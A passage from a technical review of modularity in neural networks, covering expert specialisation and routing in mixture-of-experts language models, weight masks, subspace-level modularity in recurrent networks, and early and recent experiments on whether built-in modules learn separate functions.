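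Routing overlapped by about 60% between solutions to the same problem by different authors, and by about the same amount between solutions to different problems by the same author. It overlapped much more between two solutions to the same problem by the same author. The author's way of writing therefore affected routing about as much as the problem did.

The 60% figure means little on its own. If 75% of the experts are needed to reach 80% of expert use, two random sets of that size will overlap by 60%. The higher overlap for the same author and problem shows that the measure detects something. But the researchers did not report the overlap when both differ, so a reader cannot tell how much either one contributes.

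The test also provides little evidence about specialisation by domain, since every text was a solution to a competition mathematics problem. It gives good reason to doubt that particular experts correspond to particular problems, but few people had proposed that. Experts that handle narrow linguistic operations should respond to an author's habits, because authors tend to repeat phrases and notation.

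### Whether an explanation makes specialisation less real

If French and English text differ along one direction in the hidden states, a linear router can send them to different experts. The proposition therefore explains how routing can follow a distinction between domains, but gives no reason to think the distinction is false. The argument does not depend on linearity, because any smooth router would give similar scores to sufficiently similar hidden states.

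Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick accept that specialisation is real and call it crucial to how well MoE models perform. In their title, they claim only that routing does not "necessarily" reflect domain expertise. They attribute specialisation to the hidden states and not to the routing architecture. This separation is too sharp, because training shapes both together. They themselves prove that load balancing can make a router ignore directions that all tokens share.

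*Self-Routing* (2026) gives a clearer example of hidden states adapting to routing. Its router has no weights, and part of the hidden state is used directly as the experts' scores. Training must therefore shape the hidden states to sort tokens usefully. From the middle layers onwards, the experts received recognisable groups of tokens, such as punctuation, numbers and function words.

The geometric argument also concerns only which experts receive a token, not what they do with it. Zhou and colleagues measured the experts' internal activity in six models and found that it depended on the domain. Two samples from the same domain shared between 58% and 74% of their top 6.25% of neurons, while samples from different domains shared between 15% and 24%. Most of this gap remained when they looked only at kinds of token that occur in every domain, so vocabulary alone does not explain it. Their score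 measures the size of a neuron's contribution, not its usefulness, but *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that giving domain experts more weight improved results by about half a point to two points.

### Many unrelated jobs in one expert

Lasy and colleagues accept that experts specialise and ask what they specialise in. Text contains far more fine-grained categories, or "micro-domains", than a layer has experts. For OLMoE, they used 32,768 features per layer, or 512 for each of the layer's 64 experts, so every expert must handle many of them. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that an expert's micro-domains are related, like anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, while the rival "superposed" hypothesis is that they are mostly unrelated.

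Their method, RouterInterp, looks for the features that cause a router to select an expert. Let $s_i$ be the score of expert $i$, and let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects expert $i$ if its margin

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

is positive. For a feature $f$ with activity $z_f$ and direction $d_f$ in the hidden state, the contribution to the margin is approximately

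$$c_{if} = z_f \, d_f^{\top} \nabla m_i .$$

If the margin is 0.3 and a feature contributes 0.5, removing the feature would lower the margin to about −0.2, and the router would no longer select the expert. RouterInterp averages each feature's positive contributions over tokens routed to the expert and subtracts the average over tokens that are not. This favours features that distinguish the expert's tokens from others. A language model then describes the expert using examples in which each feature is active, some routed to the expert and some not.

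To test the two hypotheses, the researchers mainly counted the topic clusters among each expert's 20 most predictive features. By this measure, experts were closer to random assortments than to single-domain specialists. Further tests on gpt-oss-20b supported this result. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict routing from the features. In layer 20, the classifiers scored 0.28 with only each token's most active feature and 0.79 with 128 features. The researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens from 16 collections, including scientific papers, legal texts and code. A few experts received tokens from one collection at well above its overall rate, but most received tokens from each collection at or below its overall rate.

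The cluster count is a demanding test of the domain hypothesis. An expert that specialises in medicine could have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospital administration, and so score 3 instead of 1. The count also weights all 20 features equally, so an expert that mostly processes one subject could look as mixed as one that processes several equally. But the figure of about 17 clusters for a random assortment assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, which would put the experts closer to random than they appear. Drawing 20 features at random from the real clusters would give the correct figure.

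The written descriptions give the superposed hypothesis more modest support. On gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on whole passages and those based on pairs of neighbouring tokens both scored 0.42. Grouping the examples by feature raised the score to 0.49. Separating an expert's functions therefore improves the descriptions, but the simpler ones already capture much of what can be predicted.

Inputs that look unrelated may also need the same operation. One gpt-oss expert responds to injuries, electronic components, the ends of brand names, code and punctuation. Several of the printed examples contain words that the model splits, such as "bruis-es", "rect-ifiers" and "Le-itz". Part of this expert's role may therefore be to complete split words, which occur in several subjects. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert with nearly that role. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts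 group tokens by similar meaning or by the processing they need.

### Where the three accounts conflict

The committee account divides experts into a small core and a large periphery, whereas the superposed account gives every expert its own mixture of functions. Under the superposed account, a committee member could be an expert whose functions include processing something common to all exam questions. It would then be a specialist in exam questions as well as in other things, so its presence in the committee would not be evidence that a few generalists do most of the model's computation.

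Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect information that all the texts share, such as syntax. If so, a committee should change when the texts have less in common, which fits the low overlap between the committees for exam questions and web text. Wang and colleagues also criticise studies of this kind for using short exam questions, because routing during a prompt poorly predicts routing during a long answer.

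Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick disagree most sharply with Lasy and colleagues about whether people can understand routing. Both papers rely on the router being linear. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that explaining expert use is at least as hard as explaining hidden states, which nobody fully understands. Lasy and colleagues instead use linearity to explain routing. Only information that a linear map can read affects the router's scores, so breaking the hidden state into linear features should reveal why the router chose an expert. Their descriptions still leave much of the routing unexplained.

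The neuron results suggest how an expert can favour one domain while handling several. Zhou and colleagues looked for experts with an unusually large share of the neurons that were important in only one domain. For a typical domain, these made up 13% to 23% of the experts in a layer, depending on the model, and held 66% to 83% of the neurons important only in that domain. They also received a larger share of that domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But they worked on other domains too, so an expert that favours medicine is not necessarily a medical module.

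This mixing makes self-sufficient pathways harder to achieve, because everything needed for medicine may be spread over experts that also do other work. It matters less for whether pathways are distinct. Suppose one expert handles herbs and C++, and another handles herbs and French grammar. The subject of a text is unclear from either expert alone, but a text that uses both is probably about herbs. Each layer of OLMoE can use more than four billion sets of eight experts. Lasy and colleagues suggest that such sets, or routes through several layers, may be easier to interpret than single experts. None of the three papers examined routes of this kind.

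## Modules that lie in directions of activity and not in single units

Lasy and colleagues suggest that one expert handles both herbs and C++. If so, that expert is not a module for either, but the network could still separate the two functions, because different functions can depend on different patterns of activity across the same units. Whether a network looks modular therefore depends partly on what researchers examine. Most studies examine neurons or experts, but some have examined individual weights or directions in the space of hidden states.

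### Masks on individual weights

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among the weights because they regarded neurons as little more than wires. Two functions can send signals through the same neuron but use different weights to compute.

To find the weights behind a sub-task in a trained and frozen network, they gave each weight a trainable number $l_i$, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$. At each step they drew a random mask from these probabilities, set the rejected weights to zero, ran the network on the sub-task alone, and adjusted the numbers to lower

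$$L = L_{\text{sub-task}} + \alpha \sum_i l_i .$$

The second term pushes every probability down, so only the weights that the sub-task needs should remain. The probabilities start at 0.9, and the final mask keeps the weights that end above 0.5. Masks can only keep or delete weights, because rescaling them might build a new function instead of revealing an existing one. Gradient descent can't adjust a yes-or-no choice, so the method computes gradients as if the choice varied smoothly.

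Csordás and colleagues designed their tests of specialisation and reuse so that the architecture discouraged the property being tested. Addition and multiplication used the same input and output units, which favours shared weights, so separate weights would be a sign of specialisation. The two sums $a+b$ and $c+d$ used different input and output units, so shared weights would be a sign of reuse.

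The networks specialised only partially. Deleting the weights for addition cut a feed-forward network's accuracy on addition to 13% and left its accuracy on multiplication at 69%. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and deleting those left accuracy on both operations at 20% or less. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, either deletion reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less.

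The lack of reuse seen with the two sums also appeared in other problems:

- **Shuffled digits.** A network learned to classify handwritten digits under a series of fixed pixel shufflings. Relearning the first layer would have been enough for each new shuffling, but tasks shared less than 20% of their later weights while unused ones remained.
- **Commands.** Networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The researchers then trained masks on examples in which "jump" appeared only alone. The masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", and in an LSTM the mask had deleted almost half of the output weights for the jump action. The networks apparently used separate weights for particular combinations instead of one rule for "twice".
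- **Photographs.** Deleting the weights that only one class of image needed cut accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% in a small classifier, and by almost 100% in a much deeper one. Other classes lost little.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse parts because routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for two sums, a network must bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same code, and ordinary weights have to move and transform the data at once. A mixture-of-experts router can send two inputs to the same expert, but it does not translate them into a common code.

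The masks seem reliable. Two masks trained separately for the same function overlapped by 93%. When the researchers copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, so that both sums could use the same hidden layers, the masks correctly showed almost complete sharing. For reasons that remain unexplained, the network still scored about 90% on a sum after they deleted that sum's weights from the hidden layers but left the input and output layers whole. It evidently had other ways to compute the sum, so a mask finds weights that are enough for a function, but other weights may be enough too.

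Masks on weights also depend on the choice of neurons, because each weight connects two particular neurons. If every neuron mixes two functions, most weights will serve both, and no mask can separate the functions.

### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must carry two quantities, $a$ for one function and $b$ for another. It could store one in each neuron, but it could also store

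$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Later layers can recover both quantities exactly, since $a = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (h_2-h_1)/\sqrt2$. If $a=3$ and $b=1$, then $h_1 \approx 1.41$ and $h_2 \approx 2.83$. With the first neuron switched off, later layers compute 2 for both quantities. With the second switched off, they compute $a=1$ and $b=-1$. Each ablation damages both functions, so a researcher who removes single neurons would conclude that the layer is not modular.

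Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the activity into (3, 1), with one function on each axis. A researcher can set the first number to zero and rotate back, which leaves the neurons at −0.71 and 0.71. Later layers then receive $a=0$ and $b=1$. This removes one function completely and leaves the other unchanged, although both neurons remain active.

A rotation cannot always separate two quantities. If $h_1 = a+b$ and $h_2 = b$, later layers recover $a$ as $h_1-h_2$ and $b$ as $h_2$. These two directions are not perpendicular, and a rotation keeps its axes perpendicular, so no rotation lets a researcher remove each quantity without disturbing the other. A linear map that also stretches and skews the space can separate them by using $h_1-h_2$ and $h_2$ as the new coordinates.

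### Three levels of modularity

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn these cases into a hierarchy. They multiply a network's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks,

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,],$$

where $z_A$ should carry function A, $z_B$ function B, and $z_{\text{res}}$ everything else. The level of modularity depends on which matrices they allow:

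- **Unit-level:** $Q$ may only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own.
- **Orthogonal:** $Q$ may rotate the space.
- **Linear:** $Q$ may be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the ratio between its greatest and smallest stretching. A rotation has a condition number of 1.

Each level includes the one before it. To remove function A, the researchers apply $Q$, set $z_A$ to zero and apply $Q^{-1}$. In a recurrent network they do this at every time step, so the network continues from the altered state.

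They learn $Q$ by training. For recurrent networks, they attach one linear readout to $z_A$ and another to $z_B$, then train $Q$ and the readouts together so that each block can produce the correct answers for its own task. This loss rewards a block for containing the information needed for its own task, but does not directly reward it for excluding the information needed for the other.

### Scores for recurrent networks

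The main test uses 256-unit recurrent networks that learned 11 short cognitive tasks. Two of the tasks, "Anti" and "DM1", have no computation in common. In Anti, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in DM1 it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

Saha and colleagues compared a network using softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive, with one using tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. They counted a unit as specialised if its activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. In the softplus network, 74% of units were specialised, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had taken such figures as evidence that tanh networks are not modular.

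The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. A simpler task, in which networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, shows how it works.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |

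The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The score is the smaller intended drop minus the larger unintended one, or about 0.28 when written as a fraction. This is better than it looks, because each judgement has two possible answers and reducing a network to guessing lowers its accuracy by only 37 points. On this task, reordering units and rotating the space both gave scores near zero, and only the more flexible linear maps separated the functions.

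For Anti and DM1, the scores were:

| Division of the hidden state | Tanh | Softplus |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Best reassignment of units found by training | 0.08 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The softplus network separates at every level, but the tanh network separates only in combinations of units, so ablating its units would have missed the division. Random directions would be correct about 20% of the time on these tasks, which puts the highest likely score at 0.75 to 0.8. The separation in the tanh network is therefore clear but far from complete.

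The softplus score is slightly lower for linear maps than for rotations, even though every rotation is a linear map. The search evidently doesn't always find the best division, so a low score is weak evidence that no good division exists.

### Why positive units tend to specialise

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that tanh networks contain functional clusters similar to those in other networks, but that these clusters don't line up with individual units. They argue that a network must place computations that could interfere with each other in perpendicular subspaces. If activity can't be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when no unit is active in both, because a sum of non-negative products is zero only if every product is zero. By this argument, such networks must use separate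 units for computations that could interfere. Tanh networks can use the same units for both, because their activity can be negative and patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for networks that encode several independent quantities with non-negative activity and low energy use. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives exact conditions for this in a simple linear model and compares these constraints to ReLU units and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

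Positivity may not be the whole explanation. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* supports a role for positivity. It reports that networks with sigmoid units, which are positive but level off like tanh, developed activity similar to that of ReLU networks. But recurrent networks with a rectified tanh, which is never negative, have also tended to form few clusters of units.

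Brains can also combine mixed units with separate subspaces. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes cortical recordings in which different kinds of response occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces, while individual neurons formed a continuum with no distinct types.

### Whether the search creates the separation

A flexible enough search can find structure that is not there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for a grammatical task that the models could not perform. Saha and colleagues avoid this result by using only linear maps, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists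 consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

As the two-neuron example shows, if later layers read two quantities along different directions, some invertible map will always give each quantity its own coordinate. Linear separation at a single moment can therefore be almost automatic. The tests on recurrent networks are more demanding because the network keeps running after each removal of activity. If the second task relied on the removed activity at any later step, its accuracy would fall too.

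Saha and colleagues also ran controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The random maps are easy to beat, since a random choice of 15 or so directions out of 256 is unlikely to capture either function. The shuffled-answer control is more informative because it shows that training a flexible map does not produce a dissociation by itself.

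The 0.47 score is still a best case rather than a typical result, because the researchers selected for high scores. Every 100 rounds of training, they estimated how much each removal would harm its intended task, and they kept the version with the largest total harm. The score is also the highest across all the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. They did measure the final scores on new trials, which guards against fitting noise.

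Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that changing activity within a subspace could affect a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This concern applies most directly to experiments that insert activity from another input. Setting a subspace to zero is less likely to activate such a pathway, but it can still put a network into a state that it never normally reaches. The small losses on the other task make general damage an unlikely explanation.

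### One pair of tasks

The scores of 0.37 and 0.47 come from one pair of tasks, Anti and DM1, out of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues chose these two tasks because they have nothing in common. They also tested two pairs that share a computation, including DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the stimuli. The highest linear scores for these pairs were 0.002 in tanh networks and 0.05 in softplus networks.

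Saha and colleagues reasonably present these failures as evidence that their method does not detect modules where none exist. But the failures also show a limit of the score, which can be zero both for a network that reuses a module well and for one that mixes everything together. If the delayed task reuses the module for comparing stimuli, removing that module harms both tasks, so a double dissociation is impossible. The ReLU networks of Jarvis, Klein and colleagues would also be hard to classify this way, because their units served several contexts.

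Driscoll and colleagues provide better evidence of reuse. They looked for fixed points, which are states where a network's activity stops changing, and tracked them while gradually switching the input from one task's label to another's. Tasks that required memory of a direction used the same ring of fixed points to store it. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared such structures, so the sharing was not caused by a shortage of units. In softplus networks, disabling one cluster of units impaired performance on the tasks that needed a particular computation but not on others.

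This result is compatible with the failure of reuse in the double-addition experiment, because Driscoll's tasks shared their input and output units and the two sums did not. Both results fit the conclusion of Csordás and colleagues that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the computations are.

### What retrieval can show

For vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ on pairs of images with the same content or the same artistic style, and on pairs of sentences with the same meaning or the same grammatical structure. They then checked whether a new item's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared the property that subspace was meant to capture. They did not remove any subspaces from these models.

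In the image model Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16.1 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7.2 with a rotation and 1.1 with reordered units. For content, the three ratios were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most other image models showed the same pattern, but the ResNet family did not.

Language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results. In Pythia 410M, the syntactic subspace was better than the semantic one at finding a sentence with the same structure. Its relative advantage was 33% with reordered units, 85% with a rotation and 94% with a linear map.

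These results show where a model holds information but don't establish that the model uses it. In the motion and colour networks, single directions predicted about 77% of the variation in motion or colour, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The style and grammar subspaces could matter just as little to the models' outputs. Retrieval also closely resembles the training objective, which pulled together items that shared a property. Random labels gave results near chance, so the separation reflects something real in the hidden states, but only removing the subspaces could show that the models use them.

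### Consequences for judging experts

An expert is a fixed group of units, so a study of experts can miss modules just as a study of neurons can. Suppose two experts add the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) to the hidden state, where the first coordinate is used for arithmetic and the second for French. Removing either expert weakens both functions. Zeroing the first coordinate removes arithmetic from both experts' outputs and leaves French intact. A low selectivity score for experts is therefore evidence against modules made of whole experts, but not against modularity in general.

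We also have less reason to expect functions to line up with units in a transformer than in a softplus network. A transformer's hidden state can take negative values, so functions can share all its coordinates and still be perpendicular. A router switches whole experts on and off, which might encourage the network to keep a function within one expert, but Lasy and colleagues found mixed experts, which suggests that this pressure is often too weak.

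Two studies of MoE models suggest that measuring whole experts can miss structure inside them. *SD-MoE* (2026) compares the weights of experts in Qwen and DeepSeek models and finds that the experts' strongest directions are highly aligned. When the researchers shuffled the order of the input tokens, activity changed more along these directions than along the others, which suggests that the strongest directions carry general information such as syntax. Experts may therefore look alike because a common component dominates all of them, while any specialisation lies in weaker directions. Zhou and colleagues found that the importance of neurons inside experts shifted during pre-training while measures of whole experts stayed stable.

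Modules in directions of activity lack some of the properties people want from pathways. A function that occupies its own subspace may be distinct, and a researcher can target it, but the model still has to run every expert that contributes to that subspace. Loading only the arithmetic directions would not save memory. The subspaces in the motion and colour networks were also not self-sufficient, since removing the residual block cut accuracy on both tasks from 87% to 72%.

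Saha and colleagues did not test any MoE models. To compare subspaces with experts directly, one could choose two functions in a model such as OLMoE, remove the best subspace for each, and then remove the best set of experts for each. If only the subspaces gave a double dissociation, the model would have modules that do not correspond to sets of experts.

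## Whether dividing a network into modules makes them specialise

Saha and colleagues searched for modules in undivided networks. Other researchers build the modules in and test whether each one learns a different function during training. The result depends heavily on how the network combines the modules' outputs, as the first work on mixtures of experts showed.

### Blended error and competitive error

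Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small expert networks together with a gating network, which does the job of a router. Earlier systems had measured the error of the experts' blended output. If $d$ is the target, $o_i$ the output of expert $i$ and $p_i$ its routing weight, that error is

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\lVert d - \sum_i p_i\, o_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

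Jacobs and colleagues argued that this error works against specialisation. Each expert has to cancel whatever error the others leave, so a change in one expert changes the goal of all the rest, and training tends to produce solutions that use many experts for every example. They replaced it with the weighted sum of each expert's own error:

$$E_{\text{compete}} = \sum_i p_i \,\lVert d - o_i \rVert^2 .$$

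Suppose the target is 1, and two experts with equal weights return 0 and 2. Their blended output is 1, so the blended error is 0 and training has nothing to correct, although both experts are wrong. The competitive error is the weighted average of the experts' individual errors, ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Reducing it moves the first expert's output up and the second's down until each can solve the example alone. Training also shifts routing weight towards any expert whose error is below the weighted average, so a small early advantage on some examples can grow into a division of labour.

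For their experiments, they used a third version that worked better:

$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i \, e^{-\frac12 \lVert d - o_i\rVert^2} .$$

The logarithmic version changes which expert learns fastest. Suppose two equally weighted experts miss the target by 1.5 and 3. With the weighted sum, the farther expert's output changes twice as fast as the closer one's. The logarithmic version also multiplies each change by the expert's share of the credit for the example, which is 0.97 for the closer expert and 0.03 for the other. The closer expert's output then changes about 15 times as fast as the other's, so the experts diverge sooner.

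The task was to identify which of four vowels was spoken, using two sound frequencies from recordings of 75 speakers. The vowels formed two overlapping pairs, and each expert could draw only one straight boundary. At first all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Small differences between them then grew, until some experts separated one pair of vowels and others the second. Mixtures of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for undivided networks with roughly as many parameters. Every network classified 90% of the test examples correctly, so specialisation sped up learning without improving accuracy.

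In every run, all but two or three experts ended with a routing weight of practically zero. Two or three were enough for this problem, so the idle experts did no harm, but the same tendency would waste most of a larger network. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found that the router's input strongly influenced how the experts divided the problem.

Most modern MoE layers again blend their experts' outputs, so when eight experts run for each token, they can cancel one another's errors as the two experts in the example do. The competitive error would be hard to apply to these layers, because a layer in the middle of a network has no target for each expert to match.

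### Collapse and overfitting in routing networks

A network can also avoid blending by running one module at a time. In a routing network, the router picks a module, applies it, and uses the result to pick the next. Gradient descent cannot adjust these yes-or-no choices directly, so researchers often train the router by reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to adjust them. In *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019) found that such networks can fail in two opposite ways.

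One is collapse, which they illustrate with data scattered around two straight lines and three modules that can each fit one line. Ideally, each line would get its own module, but the router may train only the module that starts closest to the data, and that module then settles on a compromise between the two lines. Collapse is hard to escape because that module is the best available at every moment.

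The other failure is overfitting, in which the network fits noise in its training data. Suppose the data lie around a single line, and the router can apply up to three modules in a row from a set that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. The possible combinations give 19 different slopes, which a router that chooses a route for each input separately can use to follow the noise in small groups of points. Rosenbaum and colleagues call this the flexibility dilemma, because a router with too little flexibility treats all inputs alike and one with too much can give a few examples their own route.

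One study tested routing on CIFAR-100, an image collection whose 100 classes fall into groups of five. The network had to pick the right class within a group. Training worked when the router chose modules using only the group label. When a single router used the hidden state instead, with no limit on the number of steps, accuracy was no better than chance. On a language task with three possible answers, the same design scored 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because it settled on a fourth output that was never correct. Giving each layer its own router helped, but only two of the training algorithms learned without collapsing, and accuracy stayed about 30% below that of the label-based routers.

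In another design, one router sorted the images by their hidden states before passing them to further routers. Nearly every routing algorithm collapsed within ten passes through the data, yet the networks were as accurate as an ordinary one. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that modules divide the work. A language model with the same kind of router overfitted. Both it and an unrouted model got more than 99.5% of the training examples right, but the routed model's test accuracy was around 10% lower.

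Rosenbaum and colleagues did little tuning, and their training methods differ from those of current language models, whose routers are much more stable. Their finding that routers did best when someone had already labelled the data by task is more general. Sorting data into tasks is a large part of the problem that a modular network is supposed to solve. Cook and colleagues also gave their network task labels.

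### Tests with a known correct division

With photographs or text, nobody knows what the right division of labour would be. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore generated data from explicit rules. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a rule number $c$, and the answer is

$$y = \alpha_c\, x_1 + \beta_c\, x_2 ,$$

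where each rule has its own coefficients. Other versions used rules suited to attention and to recurrent networks. The number of rules $R$ ranged from 2 to 32, and the modular networks always had as many modules as rules, so a perfect division would give each rule a module of its own.

They compared four designs:

- **Monolithic:** one undivided network.
- **Modular:** each module produces an output and a confidence score from the whole input, and the scores determine the weights in the blend.
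- **Modular-op:** the weights depend only on the rule number.
- **GT-Modular** (for "ground truth"): the researchers send each rule to its own module.

Two of their measures show why collapse and specialisation need separate tests. Let $p(m)$ be the average weight of module $m$, and let $I(m;r)$ be the mutual information between modules and rules, which is how much the active module reveals about the rule. Then

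$$C_{\text{worst}} = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m), \qquad S_{\text{IMI}} = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R}.$$

Lower is better for both. With four rules and four modules, some possible outcomes are:

| Division of labour | Collapse ($C_{\text{worst}}$) | Lack of specialisation ($S_{\text{IMI}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| All modules share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
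| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks. Those divided by hand usually performed best and learned faster. The ordinary modular networks beat the undivided ones, but often only by a small margin. Their modules were more specialised than random weights would make them, but far less than in a perfect division. Collapse and lack of specialisation both got worse as the number of rules rose, even though specialisation helped most when there were many rules. With only a few rules, an undivided network often did as well or better.

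Basing the weights on the rule number alone improved specialisation only marginally, so recognising which rule applied was not the main difficulty. The modular networks could represent a perfect division, since the GT-Modular design is a special case of the other two, but training did not produce it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need additional inductive biases.

This is strong evidence that modules and gradient descent are not enough to produce specialisation. It is less informative about MoE language models, because the networks tested had no top-k selection or load-balancing loss, and the researchers did not tune the training settings. The loss also measured only the error of the blended output, a measure that Jacobs and colleagues had rejected. Blending can make some modules unnecessary. If one module computes $2x_1$ and another $2x_2$, an equal blend gives $x_1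 + x_2$, so a rule with both coefficients equal to 1 needs no module of its own. And because every module received the rule number, one module could learn several rules.

### How separate and how small modules must be

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) directly varies the separation between modules. Its network has two recurrent modules of 100 neurons, and each receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module can recognise its own digit, and the only information it needs to send the other module is whether that digit is odd or even.

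If a fraction $p$ of the possible links between the modules exists, a standard measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)} .$$

$Q$ runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to 0.5, when there are no links between the modules. On two of three measures of specialisation, the modules began to specialise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links between them in each direction. The third measure, which used weight masks similar to those of Csordás and colleagues, rose more gradually, but increased substantially only above about $Q = 0.4$. At $Q = 0.35$, when about 18% of the possible links between modules exist, a network could have almost no specialisation.

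Béna and Goodman (2025) used modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation in networks with $Q$ above 0.4, which researchers usually regard as very modular. For their main measure, they trained a separate network to read each digit from one module's activity, then rescaled its accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect reading scored 1. If each module scores 0.9 for its own digit and 0.7 for the other, the network's specialisation is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

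They then looked for conditions that increased specialisation. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of links mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker and module size mattered most. The modules then specialised only when one module was too small to recognise both digits. This second arrangement is closer to an MoE, where a router can send any token to any expert. Its result also fits the vowel experiment, in which a single straight boundary could not separate all four vowels.

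How much the modules specialised also depended on the data. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because one digit then often revealed the other. They specialised more when the inputs were letters from two separate sets.

Competition between the modules reduced specialisation here. In one design, the more confident module gave the final answer, and often one module ended up making most of the decisions, for which it needed information about both digits. The competitive error of Jacobs and colleagues divides a set of examples among experts, but every example in this task needs both modules.

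Specialisation also changed within a single trial, so a module can look specialised at one moment and unspecialised a few steps later. With many links between the modules, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, both modules first came to represent the digit already visible.

These scores can understate specialisation because they measure what information a module holds, not what work it does. A module that sees only its own digit can learn about the other digit only through the links. If the other module recognises that digit and passes on the answer, the score falls even though the modules have divided the work. This objection applies less to the experiments in which both modules saw both digits.

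The experts in one MoE layer have no direct links, but they all add their outputs to the same hidden state, which every later expert can receive. They are therefore much closer to Béna and Goodman's densely linked modules than to fully separate ones in how much information can pass between them.

### A known division in natural text

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a test from real text with a known division by language, using Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Their basic model was a small transformer with one MoE layer. The layer had 32 experts, four of which were active for each token, so each of the eight languages could have four experts of its own.

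Some tokens, such as digits and punctuation, occur in all eight languages. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token and used its confidence to separate language-specific tokens from general ones. A "reference router" then sent the language-specific tokens to their language's four experts and left the rest to learned routing. It worked best when about half the tokens counted as language-specific, and with that split, it gave a lower loss than any fully learned router. Forcing every token into a language group gave the worst results, even with languages this different.

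Falke and colleagues measured specialisation by "routing purity" and compared it with how evenly the model used its experts. With $E$ experts, let $f_i$ be the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $f_{i,d}$ the share that go to expert $i$ and come from language $d$. Then

$$\text{purity} = \frac1E \sum_{i=1}^{E} \frac{\max_d f_{i,d}}{f_i}, \qquad \text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\!\Big(f_i, \frac1E\Big).$$

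Purity was calculated only for language-specific tokens. If these are equally common in all eight languages, routing that ignores language gives a purity of about 0.125. Utilisation is 1 if all experts receive equal shares, and 0.5 if half receive equal shares and the rest receive nothing.

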